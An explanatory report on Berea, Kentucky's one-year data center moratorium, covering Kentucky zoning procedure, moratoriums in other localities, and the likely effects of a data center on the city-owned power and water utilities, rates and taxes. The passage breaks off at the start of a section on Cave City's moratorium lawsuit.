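# The one-year data center moratorium in Berea, Kentucky

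## How Kentucky cities and counties control data centers

On November 17, 2026, the city council of Berea, a college town in Madison County, Kentucky, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers (Burris, *Berea implements one-year data center moratorium*, 2026). A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on a given use of land. Other Kentucky cities and counties had passed data center moratoriums earlier that year. Kentucky has no statewide rule on where data centers can be built, so local governments decide, mainly through zoning.

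### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a report to the legislature by a state agency, the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission, divides most of them into three groups. Enterprise facilities serve the computing needs of the company that runs them. Colocation facilities rent space and power to many tenants. Hyperscale data centers are very large campuses operated by a single company, typically with more than 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity.

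A megawatt (MW) is a unit of electric power, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A facility running at a steady 100 MW uses about as much electricity as 80,000 average homes. Smaller data centers generally have a capacity of 1 to 5 MW, according to *See where data center developers are looking to build in Kentucky*, a list that the news site Kentucky Lantern updated on October 22, 2026. The campus that Meta plans in Mason County would use 1.2 GW. The coal-fired power station in the same county can produce at most about 1.3 GW.

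Kentucky has long had small data centers that support cloud storage and other online services, but the new facilities for artificial intelligence run large clusters of power-intensive computers. *Utilities report as many as 30 data centers under discussion in Kentucky* (Niemeyer, 2026) compared their electricity use to the output of entire power plants. Developers therefore look first for places with spare power. The Hoptown Chronicle reported that they have turned to idled industrial sites, including a former steel mill in Boyd and Greenup counties. In Bell County, a developer wanted to use more than 300 MW of transmission capacity left over from inactive coal mines.

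The energy commission also lists low industrial electricity rates, available land, abundant water and a growing fiber network among Kentucky's attractions for data centers. In *Cities Vary Responses to Data Center Interest* (2026), the Kentucky League of Cities, which represents city governments, adds a mild climate, state tax incentives and a lack of regulation.

### Operating and proposed sites

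In June 2026 the energy commission counted 37 data centers in Kentucky, 24 of them in Jefferson County, where Louisville is. As of October 2026 no hyperscale data center was operating in the state, but at least one was under construction, in West Louisville, according to WKMS's *For some Kentuckians, data centers are top of mind* (2026). The local utility has secured an initial 335 MW for that campus, which will later expand to 402 MW. The developers were aiming to open a first phase of 130 MW in late 2026.

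The claim that Kentucky has no hyperscale facility is true only if Bitcoin mines don't count. The Kentucky Lantern list includes a 150 MW mining campus in Marshall County that has operated since 2019 and would pass the 100 MW mark on size alone.

Counts of proposed sites are less certain. Just before the November 3, 2026, election, WKMS's *six Kentucky counties where data centers could factor into local elections* reported hyperscale proposals in nearly 20 counties. The Lantern's October 22 list showed planned projects in 15 counties. Some of those projects were well below hyperscale size, such as a 25 to 30 MW project in Pikeville. Madison County was not on the list, although the energy commission had named it in June, without details, as a county where projects were under consideration.

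Utilities report larger numbers because they count inquiries. Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities, sister companies that together form the state's largest utility, told regulators in March 2026 that they had 29 potential data center projects. They gave at least an even chance of going ahead to 11 of them, with a combined demand of about 3.5 GW. East Kentucky Power Cooperative had 11 active projects seeking more than 10 GW. For comparison, Kentucky's utilities together generated at most 18.4 GW in the summer of 2024.

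These figures measure interest better than they predict construction, because developers often explore several locations at once without committing to any. Byron Gary, an attorney at the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental law and advocacy group, told Niemeyer that the utility's probabilities appeared to rest on business judgment with no objective basis. The utility disagreed, saying it bases each category on specific, observable actions and commitments. For example, it calls a project "imminent" once it has evaluated the infrastructure and the site.

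### How zoning works

Chapter 100 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes allows cities and counties to plan and zone, but no county has to. As of 2025, 58 of Kentucky's 120 counties had adopted planning, and 40 of those had also adopted zoning, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties' *Planning and zoning 101 for counties*.

Before a county can zone land, it must set up a planning commission, which prepares a comprehensive plan covering goals, land use, transportation and community facilities. Once the commission and the county's governing body have adopted the land use part, the county may enact interim zoning for up to 12 months while the commission finishes the rest. It can enact permanent zoning after the plan is complete.

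Zoning divides land into districts, such as residential, commercial, industrial and agricultural, and sets out what owners may build in each. A use can have one of two standings in a district:

- A permitted use needs no case-by-case approval. If the project meets the written standards, the owner may build.
- A conditional use needs a permit of its own, which the owner can get only after a public hearing and on stated conditions.

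The same use can be permitted in one district and conditional in another. Bowling Green's June 2026 regulations, for instance, make data centers a conditional use in light industrial zones and a permitted use in heavy industrial zones.

Whether zoning rules make data centers a permitted use or a conditional use matters a great deal to residents near a site. Where data centers are a permitted use, a local government has little or no control over how they operate, as WKU Public Radio noted in *Cave City leaders advance temporary ban on data center development* (2026). If a data center needs a conditional use permit, neighbors get a hearing and officials can set terms on matters such as noise, water and hours of generator testing.

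Many ordinances do not mention data centers. KLC says this is usual for Kentucky cities because their zoning regulations were written without such facilities in mind. Officials who receive an application must then decide which existing category fits. In Simpson County, a proposal for a data center with its own power generation came in under the category "service establishment". Ashley Wilmes, executive director of the Kentucky Resources Council, said that category was meant for laundromats and hair salons (Ramlagan, 2026, *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium*). The developer TenKey LandCo is now suing Simpson County over an ordinance that requires it to get a conditional use permit.

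If a zoning ordinance doesn't address data centers, a local government can add rules through a text amendment, which changes the ordinance's wording for everyone. A rezoning, by contrast, moves one property into another district. Boyle County paused applications while it worked on its wording because, according to its *Resolution on Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), neither its zoning ordinance nor its comprehensive plan specifically addressed data centers.

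### Who decides

The city council makes zoning law inside city limits, and the county's fiscal court makes it in unincorporated areas. Despite its name, a fiscal court is the elected governing body of a Kentucky county, led by a judge-executive. State law gives fiscal courts the same legislative powers over planning and zoning that cities have, except in counties with a consolidated local government, according to Justia's *Grant of legislative powers to fiscal courts* (2025). A city and a county may share a planning commission and still have different zoning regulations.

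Daviess County's fiscal court adopted a moratorium in May 2026, but Judge-Executive Charlie Castlen said that the county seat, Owensboro, could still go ahead with data centers. The county attorney gave the same legal opinion, according to WKU Public Radio's *Daviess Co. leaders throw cold water on data center projects*. Similarly, Berea's vote governs land inside the city, not the rest of Madison County. Lexington has a merged city and county government, so a single council vote paused data center permits throughout Fayette County, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026).

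The planning commission is an appointed body that reviews proposed rules, holds hearings and makes recommendations to the council or the fiscal court, which takes the final vote. In Murray, a city in western Kentucky, the commission held a hearing on draft data center rules in June 2026 and then voted to revise them in light of public comments. The mayor urged the commission to send the draft to the council unchanged, with the comments attached, so that the council could begin its readings the following week. WKMS reported the exchange in *Murray City Council approves moratorium on data center applications for one week* (2026).

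State officials have so far left siting decisions to these local bodies. Governor Andy Beshear signed an executive order in August 2026 that requires developers to submit an energy plan and commit to paying their share of taxes. Beshear said the order "doesn't say yes to any data center" and that each local jurisdiction decides whether to welcome a project, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties' *Beshear issues executive order establishing framework for data centers*.

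A utility generally must serve any customer in its territory who meets the connection requirements and the approved terms, according to the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission. A town that objects to a data center therefore cannot count on the power company to turn it away, which makes the local land-use decision more important.

### What a moratorium does

A moratorium on data centers stops a local government from accepting or approving applications for them during a fixed period. Edmonson County's one-year moratorium, for example, stops the county from accepting, reviewing, approving or processing permits, licenses, rezoning requests and other applications, according to WNKY's *Edmonson County enacts one-year moratorium on Data Centers, AI Facilities*. It covers cryptocurrency mines and AI facilities as well as traditional data centers, but exempts existing facilities and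 businesses that use ordinary commercial computer systems. During the year, county officials plan to consult engineers, utilities and planners, and they may draft permanent regulations.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no built-in end date. Woodford County and its cities enacted bans in September 2026 (LEX 18, *Woodford County moves to ban data centers, citing farmland preservation*). A permanent zoning rule can instead allow data centers in certain districts and on certain terms. Local officials disagree about how much they may restrict data centers. Castlen, whose county adopted a moratorium, said, "I don't think you can outright ban a business" (Kentucky Lantern, *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers*, 2026).

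In the same article, Randy Strobo, a Louisville environmental attorney, said that moratoriums give local governments time to catch up with a large and intensive new land use. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that they signal to data centers and other large employers that an area is closed for business. A developer has also raised a legal question about moratoriums in a lawsuit against Cave City, a small city near Mammoth Cave National Park.

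Garrard County, Madison County's neighbor to the west, concluded that it could not impose a moratorium because it has no planning and zoning. Officials said so after speaking to lawyers at the Kentucky Association of Counties, according to the minutes of the Garrard County Fiscal Court's *Regular Meeting* (2026) of July 13. Developers there don't need zoning approval, so the county has no zoning applications to put on hold.

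The fiscal court turned to an ordinary ordinance instead, although no data center company had contacted the county. LEX 18's *Kentucky Data Centers* reports that the court used a model from the Kentucky Resources Council, which publishes one version for counties with planning and zoning and another for counties without. At the first reading, a magistrate (a member of the fiscal court) asked for a larger setback, the buffer distance a facility must keep, because of the constant noise. The court raised it from 1,500 to 2,000 feet and approved the reading without opposition.

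Garrard County's conclusion is its own reading of the law, not a court ruling. The wording of the ordinances also varies. Allen County's prohibits the construction, development and operation of data centers for two years, according to WNKY's *Allen County pauses data center development for two years*, while Edmonson County's stops applications. A ban on building depends less clearly on a zoning process, though it may be open to challenge on other grounds.

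### The spread of moratoriums in 2026

By August 12, 2026, more than a dozen local governments in Kentucky had passed moratoriums, according to WVXU's *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium* (2026). Some were responding to a known project, while others acted before any developer had appeared. Officials in Rowan County said that no company had approached them, as Barber reported in *Rowan County approves two-year data center moratorium ahead of potential projects* (2026). London's city leaders wanted time to study what had happened in other communities, according to LEX 18's *London City Council passes 2-year data center moratorium, approves EMS agreement* (2026).

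The table gives a selection, in order of date.

| Place | Length | Date adopted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave City | One year | May 20 | KLC |
| Daviess County | One year | May 28 | WKU Public Radio |
| Allen County | Two years | By early June | WNKY |
| Edmonson County | One year | June 8 | WNKY |
| Lexington | To October 31, 2027, after an extension | June 9 | City of Lexington |
| Murray | One week | June 11 | WKMS |
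| Bell County | Two years | July | Ramlagan; Kentucky Lantern |
| London | To September 30, 2028 | August 3 | LEX 18 |
| Mercer County | One year | August 11 | WVXU |
| Rowan County | Two years | By September 1 | Barber |
| Berea | One year | November 17 | Burris |

Murray's moratorium was for one week, while most of the other places on the list chose a year or more. The city already had a draft zoning ordinance nearly ready and no applications waiting, and it wanted to shorten the time in which a developer could apply before the new rules took effect. Its mayor had earlier ruled out a moratorium for fear of legal repercussions.

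## What Berea's council decided in November 2026

Berea's moratorium gives the city one year to research data centers and possibly pass more legislation, according to Burris. It does not commit the council to a permanent rule. One official described the moratorium as a preemptive step, and the report's headline quotes an official calling it "just a first step".

"Preemptive" suggests that the city acted before it had an application to decide. Developers may still have made inquiries, and the state energy commission had already listed Madison County in June among the places with projects under consideration.

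Searches did not turn up the measure's text, ordinance number, reading dates or vote count. They also did not show how it defines a data center, whether it has exemptions, exactly when it ends, who the official was, or whether a developer had approached the city. Without the text, it is unclear whether Berea's moratorium halts applications, as Edmonson County's does, or prohibits construction and operation, as Allen County's does.

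### Where the moratorium applies

The moratorium applies inside Berea's city limits, which the city can extend by annexing land. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Berea, Kentucky* lists three annexations filed in 2023: a 28.71-acre tract on Mayde Road, 1.26 acres belonging to the Berea Industrial Development Authority, and 0.44 acres on Ginger Drive. If the city annexed a possible data center site during the moratorium, the wording of the measure would determine whether the pause covered it.

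The Madison County Fiscal Court makes the rules outside Berea and the county's other cities. Searches found no data center moratorium or ordinance from the county or from Richmond, the county seat. The Madison County Fiscal Court's *Agenda* (2026) for July 14 had no item on data centers, but the meeting was four months before Berea's vote, so this is weak evidence of the county's current position. Unless the county or Richmond has restricted data centers, a developer who cannot apply in Berea could still look for a site elsewhere in Madison County.

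A data center was proposed in the county as early as December 2023. WEKU's *Proposal made to fund, build data center on grounds of Blue Grass* (2023) reports that two citizen boards that advise on the destruction of chemical weapons heard a proposal that month to build one on the grounds of the Blue Grass Army Depot. It is unclear whether anyone took the proposal further. The depot is at Richmond, so Berea's moratorium does not apply there.

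### How Berea makes a permanent rule

Berea's zoning rules are in its Land Management and Development Ordinance. The city would normally add permanent rules for data centers by passing a text amendment to that ordinance.

The city worked on such an amendment in the spring and summer of 2026. It concerned qualified manufactured homes, which are factory-built houses that meet set standards. The amendment would make them a permitted use in all residential districts. Berea City Council's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June 16 show most of the steps:

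1. **Work session.** The planning commission discussed manufactured homes on May 12. The executive director of the Kentucky Manufactured Housing Institute, an industry group, came to speak on the subject.
2. **Public hearing.** The commission held its hearing on June 9. The city put video of both the work session and the hearing online.
3. **Recommendation.** After a hearing, the commission sends its recommendation to the city council.
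4. **First reading.** The council held a half-hour work session on the change on June 16, before its regular meeting. At the meeting, the city's lawyer, Jerry Gilbert, read the amendment aloud in full as Ordinance #10-2026. The council did not vote on it.
5. **Second reading.** The council votes at a later meeting.

The council took final votes on four other ordinances the same evening, including the annual budget and a new pay scale for city employees. Each time, Gilbert read only the title or a summary, a member moved to adopt the ordinance, and the council voted by roll call. All eight members voted yes on all four.

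Other Kentucky governments follow a similar order. Mercer County's fiscal court also could take no official action at the first reading. The county's *Planning & Zoning* page lists KRS 100.211 as the procedure the court must follow for its data center rules. That section is in Chapter 100, the part of state law under which Berea zones land.

Residents can best influence the details at the planning commission stage, when the draft is still open to changes and the commission has to hold a hearing. By the first reading, the council has a finished text. Residents can also speak at council meetings, although nobody did during public comments on June 16.

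A data center amendment could take the same form as the amendment for manufactured homes, but make data centers a conditional use in some districts rather than a permitted use. The council could also set standards for noise, water or distance from homes. Making these choices would take more work than the amendment procedure.

### Whether one year is enough

The manufactured-homes amendment went from the commission's work session to its first reading in five weeks. The council meets on the first and third Tuesdays of each month, according to the City of Berea's *Council Agendas* page, so the earliest regular meeting for a second reading was July 7. A second reading on that date would bring the total to eight weeks.

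If the moratorium runs for exactly one year from the vote, it will end on November 17, 2027. The council's last regular meeting before then is on November 16. The table works back from that meeting, with the commission's steps and the first reading in the same weeks of the month as in 2026.

| Step | Manufactured homes, 2026 | Latest date for data center rules, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning commission work session | May 12 | September 14 |
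| Planning commission hearing | June 9 | October 12 |
| First reading | June 16 | October 19 |
| Second reading | July 7 at the earliest | November 16 |

On this schedule, the city would have about ten months for research and drafting before the commission's work session. It would have no time for a second hearing or a major rewrite. Data center rules are more likely to need both than the manufactured-homes amendment was, because no state law specifies what Berea must put in them. The manufactured-homes amendment may have been unusually simple. Berea's minutes do not give a reason for it, but Kenton County Fiscal Court (2026) took up an amendment on the same subject to comply with a 2025 state law, House Bill 160. If Berea was responding to the same law, the legislature had already settled much of the content.

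The timelines in Lexington and Mercer County suggest a slower estimate. The City of Lexington says its planning commission has up to 60 days after a text amendment begins to send the council a recommendation. Mercer County held three public meetings at the planning stage and went through more than one draft. Its commission recommended the final draft on July 30, 2026, and the fiscal court scheduled the second reading for September 28, another 60 days later.

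If Berea needed 60 days for each stage, it would have to begin the formal process by about July 20, 2027, which would leave eight months for research. One year is therefore enough time for the procedure, provided the city starts drafting well before the summer. If the year ends without new rules or an extension, the city will have to judge any application under its existing zoning ordinance.

### Who will write the rules

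The city's Codes and Planning Department, which handles zoning, development, permits and code enforcement, would normally do much of the preparation, and the planning commission would then review the draft. The department's administrator in June 2026 was Amanda Haney, who briefed the council on the manufactured-homes hearings. The city also owns its utilities, and their general manager, Kevin Howard, reports at council meetings, where members can question him directly about a large new customer.

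The city council has the final vote. In June its members were Mike Barnett, Steve Caudill, Jerry Little, John Payne, Barry Poynter, Teresa Scenters, Katie Startzman and Ronnie Terrill, and Bruce Fraley presided as mayor. The City of Berea's undated *City Council* page lists Steve Davis in place of Barnett.

The council may have different members when it considers permanent rules. Kentucky city council members serve two-year terms, and the council voted on the moratorium two weeks after the November 3 election. The members who take office in January 2027, with more than ten months of the moratorium left, will decide whether the city needs further legislation.

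## What a data center would mean for Berea's electricity, water and budget

Berea owns its electric, water and sewer utilities, so a data center could become the city's largest utility customer. Zoning rules would not determine what that customer pays, or who covers the cost if it leaves. During the year of research, the city has to find out how much power and water it can supply and how a very large customer would affect everyone else's bills. It also has to judge whether the jobs and tax revenue would be worth the risk. Without a specific project to study, it can start from its own capacity and the sizes of projects elsewhere in Kentucky.

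### What the city's utilities supply

Berea Municipal Utilities (BMU) supplies electricity to about 5,320 homes and businesses through two substations and 93 miles of lines. It buys all its power from the Kentucky Municipal Energy Agency (KYMEA), which a group of city-owned utilities created to buy power jointly. KYMEA took over Berea's full supply on May 1, 2024, according to the American Public Power Association.

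BMU sold 119,680 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in 2023 for just under $10 million, an average of 8.35 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). One MWh is 1,000 kWh, the energy that a steady load of 1 MW uses in an hour.

The City of Berea's *Due Diligence Report* (2018) is old, but it is the best guide to how much power the city needs at its busiest hour, which yearly sales do not show. It describes plans to buy 25 MW of capacity all year and another 10 MW in winter, when demand is highest. That suggests a peak of up to 35 MW, although these were planned purchases, not measured demand.

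A second, lower estimate puts Berea's peak demand at about 24 MW. It assumes that Berea's peak is about 1.7 times its average load, a ratio taken from a regional projection. KYMEA (2022) projected that the eight utilities it then fully supplied would need about 259 MW at peak and 1,307,961 MWh in total in 2023.

Berea Municipal Utilities (BMU) says the city's water plant can treat 6 million gallons a day and treats about 3.1 million in a typical 14-hour run. The water comes from three reservoirs that together hold 800 million gallons. BMU reports that it supplies nearly 4,200 meters of its own and 5,450 in the Southern Madison Water District, so more than half of the meters that depend on Berea's water belong to a separate district.

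The sewage plant has less spare capacity. It is designed to treat 4.3 million gallons a day and treats about 3.5 million, according to Berea Municipal Utilities. It can pass through up to 13 million gallons a day when necessary, but a data center would discharge wastewater every day.

### How much electricity a data center would use

Berea's electricity sales in 2023 were 119,680 MWh, which, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives an average load of about 13.7 MW. The table compares this load with the sizes of three data centers: the computing company Soluna's site in Calloway County, a project discussed for Lexington, and the campus proposed at Cave City.

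| Load | Average MW | MWh per year | Compared with Berea |
|---|---|---|---|
| All BMU customers, 2023 | 13.7 | 119,680 | 1 |
| Soluna, Calloway County | 25 | 219,000 | 1.8 times |
| Lexington project | About 70 | 613,200 | 5.1 times |
| Cave City project | 1,200 | 10,512,000 | 88 times |

The data center figures assume that each site runs at full capacity all year. Real sites use somewhat less, but even at 80 percent of capacity, the smallest of the three would use about one and a half times as much electricity as all of BMU's current customers combined.

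BMU would have to get this power through KYMEA, which supplied 1,355,730 MWh in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, according to KYMEA's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). That averages about 155 MW across all the members it fully supplies. A 25 MW data center would raise KYMEA's sales by 16 percent, and a 70 MW one would raise them by 45 percent. The Cave City project would need almost eight times as much power as KYMEA supplies now.

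KYMEA does not appear to have that much power to spare. When Berea and the much smaller city of Benham joined its full-supply program in 2024, it signed a contract for 35 MW, partly to serve them. It is also building a 75 MW gas-fired plant, but it needs that plant to make up for the power it will lose when a contract with Duke Energy ends in June 2027. The plant resulted from a 2023 resource plan and should open in the summer of 2027. If a large data center needed a similar plant, the city would have to consider the power supply years before the data center opened.

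A small city can nevertheless run a utility with a very large load. Coffeyville, Kansas, had 5,755 electric customers in 2023, only a few hundred more than Berea, but sold 806,282 MWh, according to the EIA. That is an average load of about 92 MW. Its average price was 7.60 cents per kWh, lower than Berea's, but households there may pay more than that, because large industrial customers usually pay lower rates and pull the average down. Coffeyville's example shows that BMU's small number of customers would not by itself rule out a 25 or 70 MW site.

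The 1.2 GW Cave City project would need its own connection to the high-voltage grid, and KYMEA would have to become a much larger organization to supply it.

### How a large customer could lower or raise bills

A utility has many costs that stay about the same however much electricity it sells, such as poles, substations, billing and repair crews. If a new customer pays more than it costs to serve, the extra money helps cover these fixed costs and other customers can pay less. If it pays less, the other customers have to make up the difference.

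A data center drawing a steady 25 MW would use 18.25 million kWh in an average month. Under Berea Municipal Utilities' (BMU) current rates, which took effect on July 8, 2026, it would pay about $1.3 million a month for energy and roughly $237,000 in demand charges, which depend on the most power a customer draws at once. The total would be about $1.54 million a month, or $18.4 million a year.

That works out to 8.4 cents per kWh, compared with KYMEA's average cost of 7.07 cents in fiscal 2025. If KYMEA could supply the extra power at that average cost and charged Berea no more, BMU would have about $3 million a year left over for its own costs. Other customers could benefit, depending on how much BMU had to spend on the new connection.

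New power might cost more than KYMEA's existing supply, however. For a 25 MW data center, every cent per kWh by which costs exceed what the customer pays comes to $2.19 million a year. The effect on households would depend on who shares the loss:

- If BMU's other customers paid all of it, their rates would rise by about 1.8 cents per kWh. A household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $18 more.
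- If KYMEA spread it across all the power it sold in fiscal 2025, the same household would pay about $1.60 more. So would similar households in KYMEA's other cities, whose councils had no vote on Berea's data center.

Household bills could rise without any change in the published rates, because BMU can add a "power cost adjustment" to the energy charges of every class of customer when its wholesale costs change. The adjustment lets the utility recover ordinary changes in fuel prices, but it could also spread the cost of serving one very large customer across all customers.

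### What happens if the customer leaves

A data center would also make BMU dependent on one company. At current rates, a 25 MW site would bring in almost twice as much revenue as all of BMU's customers did in 2023. If the company closed the site or never built it at full size, BMU could be left paying for a substation that nobody else needed, and KYMEA could be left with power it had agreed to buy.

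BMU requires commercial and industrial customers to deposit the equivalent of two average monthly bills, which would be about $3.1 million for a 25 MW data center. Wholesale power for the site would cost about $15.5 million a year at KYMEA's fiscal 2025 average. When Berea joined KYMEA, the agency bought 35 MW under a three-year contract. A contract of that length for the data center would be worth about $46 million. KYMEA could recover some of that by reselling power the data center did not use, but if market prices had fallen, the deposit would be small compared with the loss.

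A Kentucky utility has overestimated demand for electricity before. Louisville Gas and Electric received approval in 1978 to build a coal-fired unit in Trimble County, but the expected growth in demand had not come by the time the unit opened in 1990. State regulators refused to let the company charge customers for 25 percent of the plant, according to the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission.

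In that case, shareholders could absorb the loss. BMU and KYMEA have no shareholders, so their customers would eventually bear any loss that reserves or insurance did not cover. The energy commission makes a similar point about electric cooperatives, which are owned by their customers, and suggests that they may need stronger financial guarantees from large customers than investor-owned utilities do.

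Several contract terms can reduce these risks:

- The data center can pay for new lines and substations before the utility builds them.
- A minimum bill can require it to pay for most of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.
- A long contract with an exit fee can cover the utility's remaining commitments if the data center closes early.
- Collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, can ensure that the money is there if the company fails.

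BMU's published rates include none of these terms. Its top rate class starts at 500 kilowatts, so a 25-megawatt data center would pay the same rates as a factory that draws one-fiftieth as much power.

Berea's council sets BMU's rates. The state Public Service Commission regulates most Kentucky utilities but does not set rates for city-owned ones, so the council could create a rate class for data centers without asking the state. The council would also have to do much of the checking that the commission does for the utilities it regulates.

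The council has less control over the supply contracts. In September 2017 it voted 6 to 1 to end Berea's agreements with KYMEA, but under Kentucky law the vote was only a recommendation to the mayor. The administration kept the agreements after an investigation. KYMEA's twelve-member board must approve any purchase of power for the agency's members. BMU's manager, Kevin Howard, is the board's vice chairman.

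### Evidence from other places

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether large new loads raise bills, partly because they cover different periods and costs. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), by Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared retail prices across US states from 2019 to 2024. Growth in demand tended to go with lower average prices, as utilities spread their fixed costs over more sales. But a state has many power plants and thousands of large customers, while a single data center in Berea could use more electricity than the rest of the city and require new supply immediately.

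People often point to Virginia, which has a large data center industry, as a warning about higher electricity bills. The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission cites projections that residential bills there will rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, with data center growth a significant contributor. Virginia had no specific protections for existing customers when the data centers came. Other causes of the projected increases include the state's renewable energy requirements and rules that let some large customers buy power elsewhere.

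The commission contrasts Virginia with Ohio, which set rules for dividing costs before most of its data centers arrived. It credits those rules with attracting investment without shifting infrastructure costs to existing customers. Other differences between the two states may explain some or all of that result, but the comparison supports setting rates before signing up a data center. Once a utility has built a plant and started charging for it, regulators have few ways to move the cost to someone else.

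Utilities reply that they already have such protections. East Kentucky Power Cooperative (EKPC), which generates power for 16 local cooperatives, says in *Data Centers* that it can accommodate data centers without raising rates. State regulators approved a special EKPC rate in October 2025 for data centers of 15 MW or more. Each data center needs its own contract, which the regulators must also approve. The developer has to pay application fees and post collateral that grows with the project, and stricter requirements apply above 250 MW.

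These protections are substantial but new, and they would be tested if a large customer failed to build or left early. EKPC has also said that serving one possible site near Maysville could require new power plant capacity, long-term power purchases from elsewhere, or both. How well the rate protected other customers would then depend on how accurately the contract covered those costs.

Ohio's Electric Cooperatives (2026) adopted a similar policy in March 2026, with a separate rate that charges data centers the full cost of serving them. Neither policy would protect BMU's customers, but EKPC's 15 MW threshold is a useful guide for Berea because a single customer of that size would use more electricity than all of BMU's customers combined used on average in 2023.

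### Water for cooling

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which its cooling system has to remove. Evaporative cooling does this by turning water into vapor. Evaporating about 0.4 gallons of water removes the heat from 1 kWh of electricity.

The cooling system also has to drain some water regularly because minerals build up in what remains. If it drains one gallon for every three that evaporate, which is a reasonable working assumption, it needs about 0.53 gallons of new water per kWh. The table applies this rate to the same three sizes, assuming that the site runs at full capacity and that evaporation removes all the heat.

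| Data center | New water per day | Drained to sewer per day | Share of spare water treatment capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 320,000 gallons | 80,000 gallons | 11% |
| 70 MW | 900,000 gallons | 220,000 gallons | 31% |
| 1.2 GW | 15.4 million gallons | 3.8 million gallons | More than five times the spare capacity |

Berea's water and sewage plants could handle the 25 MW site and probably the 70 MW one. The 70 MW site would use more than a quarter of the sewage plant's spare design capacity, leaving less for new homes and other businesses. A 1.2 GW site with this kind of cooling would need more than twice the water the treatment plant can produce.

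A data center would strain Berea's water supply more in a dry year. BMU supplies about 1 billion gallons a year, or 2.7 million a day, so full reservoirs would last about 290 days without rain. A 70 MW data center with evaporative cooling would cut that to about 220 days. Both figures would be lower in practice because reservoirs lose water to evaporation and a utility cannot use every gallon. A data center also needs the most cooling in hot weather, when reservoir levels may already be falling.

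Closed-loop cooling avoids most of this demand. It recirculates the same fluid and uses fans or chillers to release the heat into the air. After the first fill, it needs only occasional top-ups. Restrooms and kitchens might then use most of the site's daily water. One hundred employees using 15 gallons each would need 1,500 gallons a day, less than 1 percent of what a 25 MW evaporative site would use.

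A data center with "closed-loop" cooling can still consume water, because some circulate fluid in a closed loop inside the building and then cool that fluid with an evaporative tower outside. A limit on gallons per day would therefore restrict water use more reliably than a rule that only requires closed-loop cooling. Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity in hot weather, and the fans can be loud.

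Virginia's legislative research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that most data centers there used about as much water as a large office building, or less, but a few used much more. Because water use varies this much, it is not a reason to treat every proposal alike, and Berea would need to see each project's cooling design early.

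The council may also want to look at its water rates, since commercial customers pay less per gallon as they use more. The largest users pay $4.14 for each additional 1,000 gallons, about 40 percent less than households pay for water beyond what their minimum charge covers. A 25 MW data center with evaporative cooling would pay about $40,000 a month for water. If it added to the need for a larger treatment plant, that revenue might not cover its share of the cost.

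### Noise and backup generators

Cooling fans run day and night, while backup generators run mostly during tests and power failures. Over open ground, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Garrard County's larger setback, 2,000 feet instead of 1,500, would therefore reduce the noise by only about 2.5 decibels, which most people would barely notice. A decibel limit at the property line would control noise more directly than a somewhat larger setback.

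A common industry standard for large data centers calls for 72 hours of fuel on site, and a stricter one calls for 96, according to the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission. A large diesel generator produces roughly 14 kWh per gallon, so a 25 MW site would need about 130,000 gallons to run for 72 hours. Large batteries can replace some of this fuel. Otherwise, Berea would need rules for fuel storage, exhaust and the hours when the operator may test its generators.

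### Jobs and tax revenue

The main arguments for a data center are construction work and taxes. The developer Panattoni says its project in Mercer County would create more than 1,500 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. Both numbers are plausible, but the construction jobs are temporary.

JLARC reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center in Virginia takes 12 to 18 months to build and may have about 1,500 workers on site at the busiest point. Once open, it employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. Panattoni's construction figure is therefore in line with the peak for one large building, and its figure for permanent jobs would fit a campus with two. Neither figure specifies how many workers would be local.

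One hundred permanent jobs would matter in a city of about 17,000 people. Kentucky cities can tax wages earned inside their limits, so Berea could tax workers who live elsewhere. At an illustrative rate of 2 percent, 100 jobs paying $80,000 each would bring in $160,000 a year. Construction could bring in more for a short time. A workforce averaging 750 people over one year, earning $70,000 each, would bring in about $1 million at the same rate.

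Property tax revenue could last longer. The 402 MW hyperscale campus under construction in Louisville has a projected investment of about $11 billion over its lifetime. At the same cost per megawatt, a 25 MW site would cost about $680 million. If Berea taxed that full amount at 10 cents per $100 of value, another illustrative rate, it would receive $680,000 a year. The county and the school district would also collect their own taxes.

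The actual amount would probably be lower. Much of the investment goes into computers, which lose value quickly, and the Louisville figure covers spending over many years. The city might also agree to a tax break to attract the project. Kentucky's sales tax exemption for qualifying data centers would not directly reduce Berea's revenue, because Kentucky cities do not levy a general sales tax.

BMU also makes a payment to the city in place of taxes, which helps limit the need for other taxes. If a data center increased the utility's income, that payment might grow, depending on how the city calculates it.

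A shortfall of one cent per kilowatt-hour on a 25 MW site's electricity would cost $2.19 million a year, more than three times the full $680,000 in property tax. The terms of the power contract could therefore matter more to Berea than the tax revenue. The council would need to see both before judging whether a project would leave residents better off.

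## Cave City: a moratorium challenged in court

Cave City adopted its one-year moratorium on May 20, 2026, and the company behind a proposed data center sued 19 days later. The company argues that the council skipped steps that state zoning law requires, and that its application was already on file when the council voted. If a court accepts the first argument, other moratoriums that Kentucky councils passed the same way would be open to challenge. The second argument would help only developers who applied before a moratorium passed.

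### How the council came to vote

Cave City covers about four square miles near Mammoth Cave National Park, and its zoning ordinance did not mention data centers. Kevin Myatt, who directs the joint planning commission for Barren County and its cities, took this to mean the city permitted them. On April 30 he told the commission that a data center could go in any commercial or industrial district without conditions, as Brown reported in *Planning commission approves data center Cave City zoning change* (2026).

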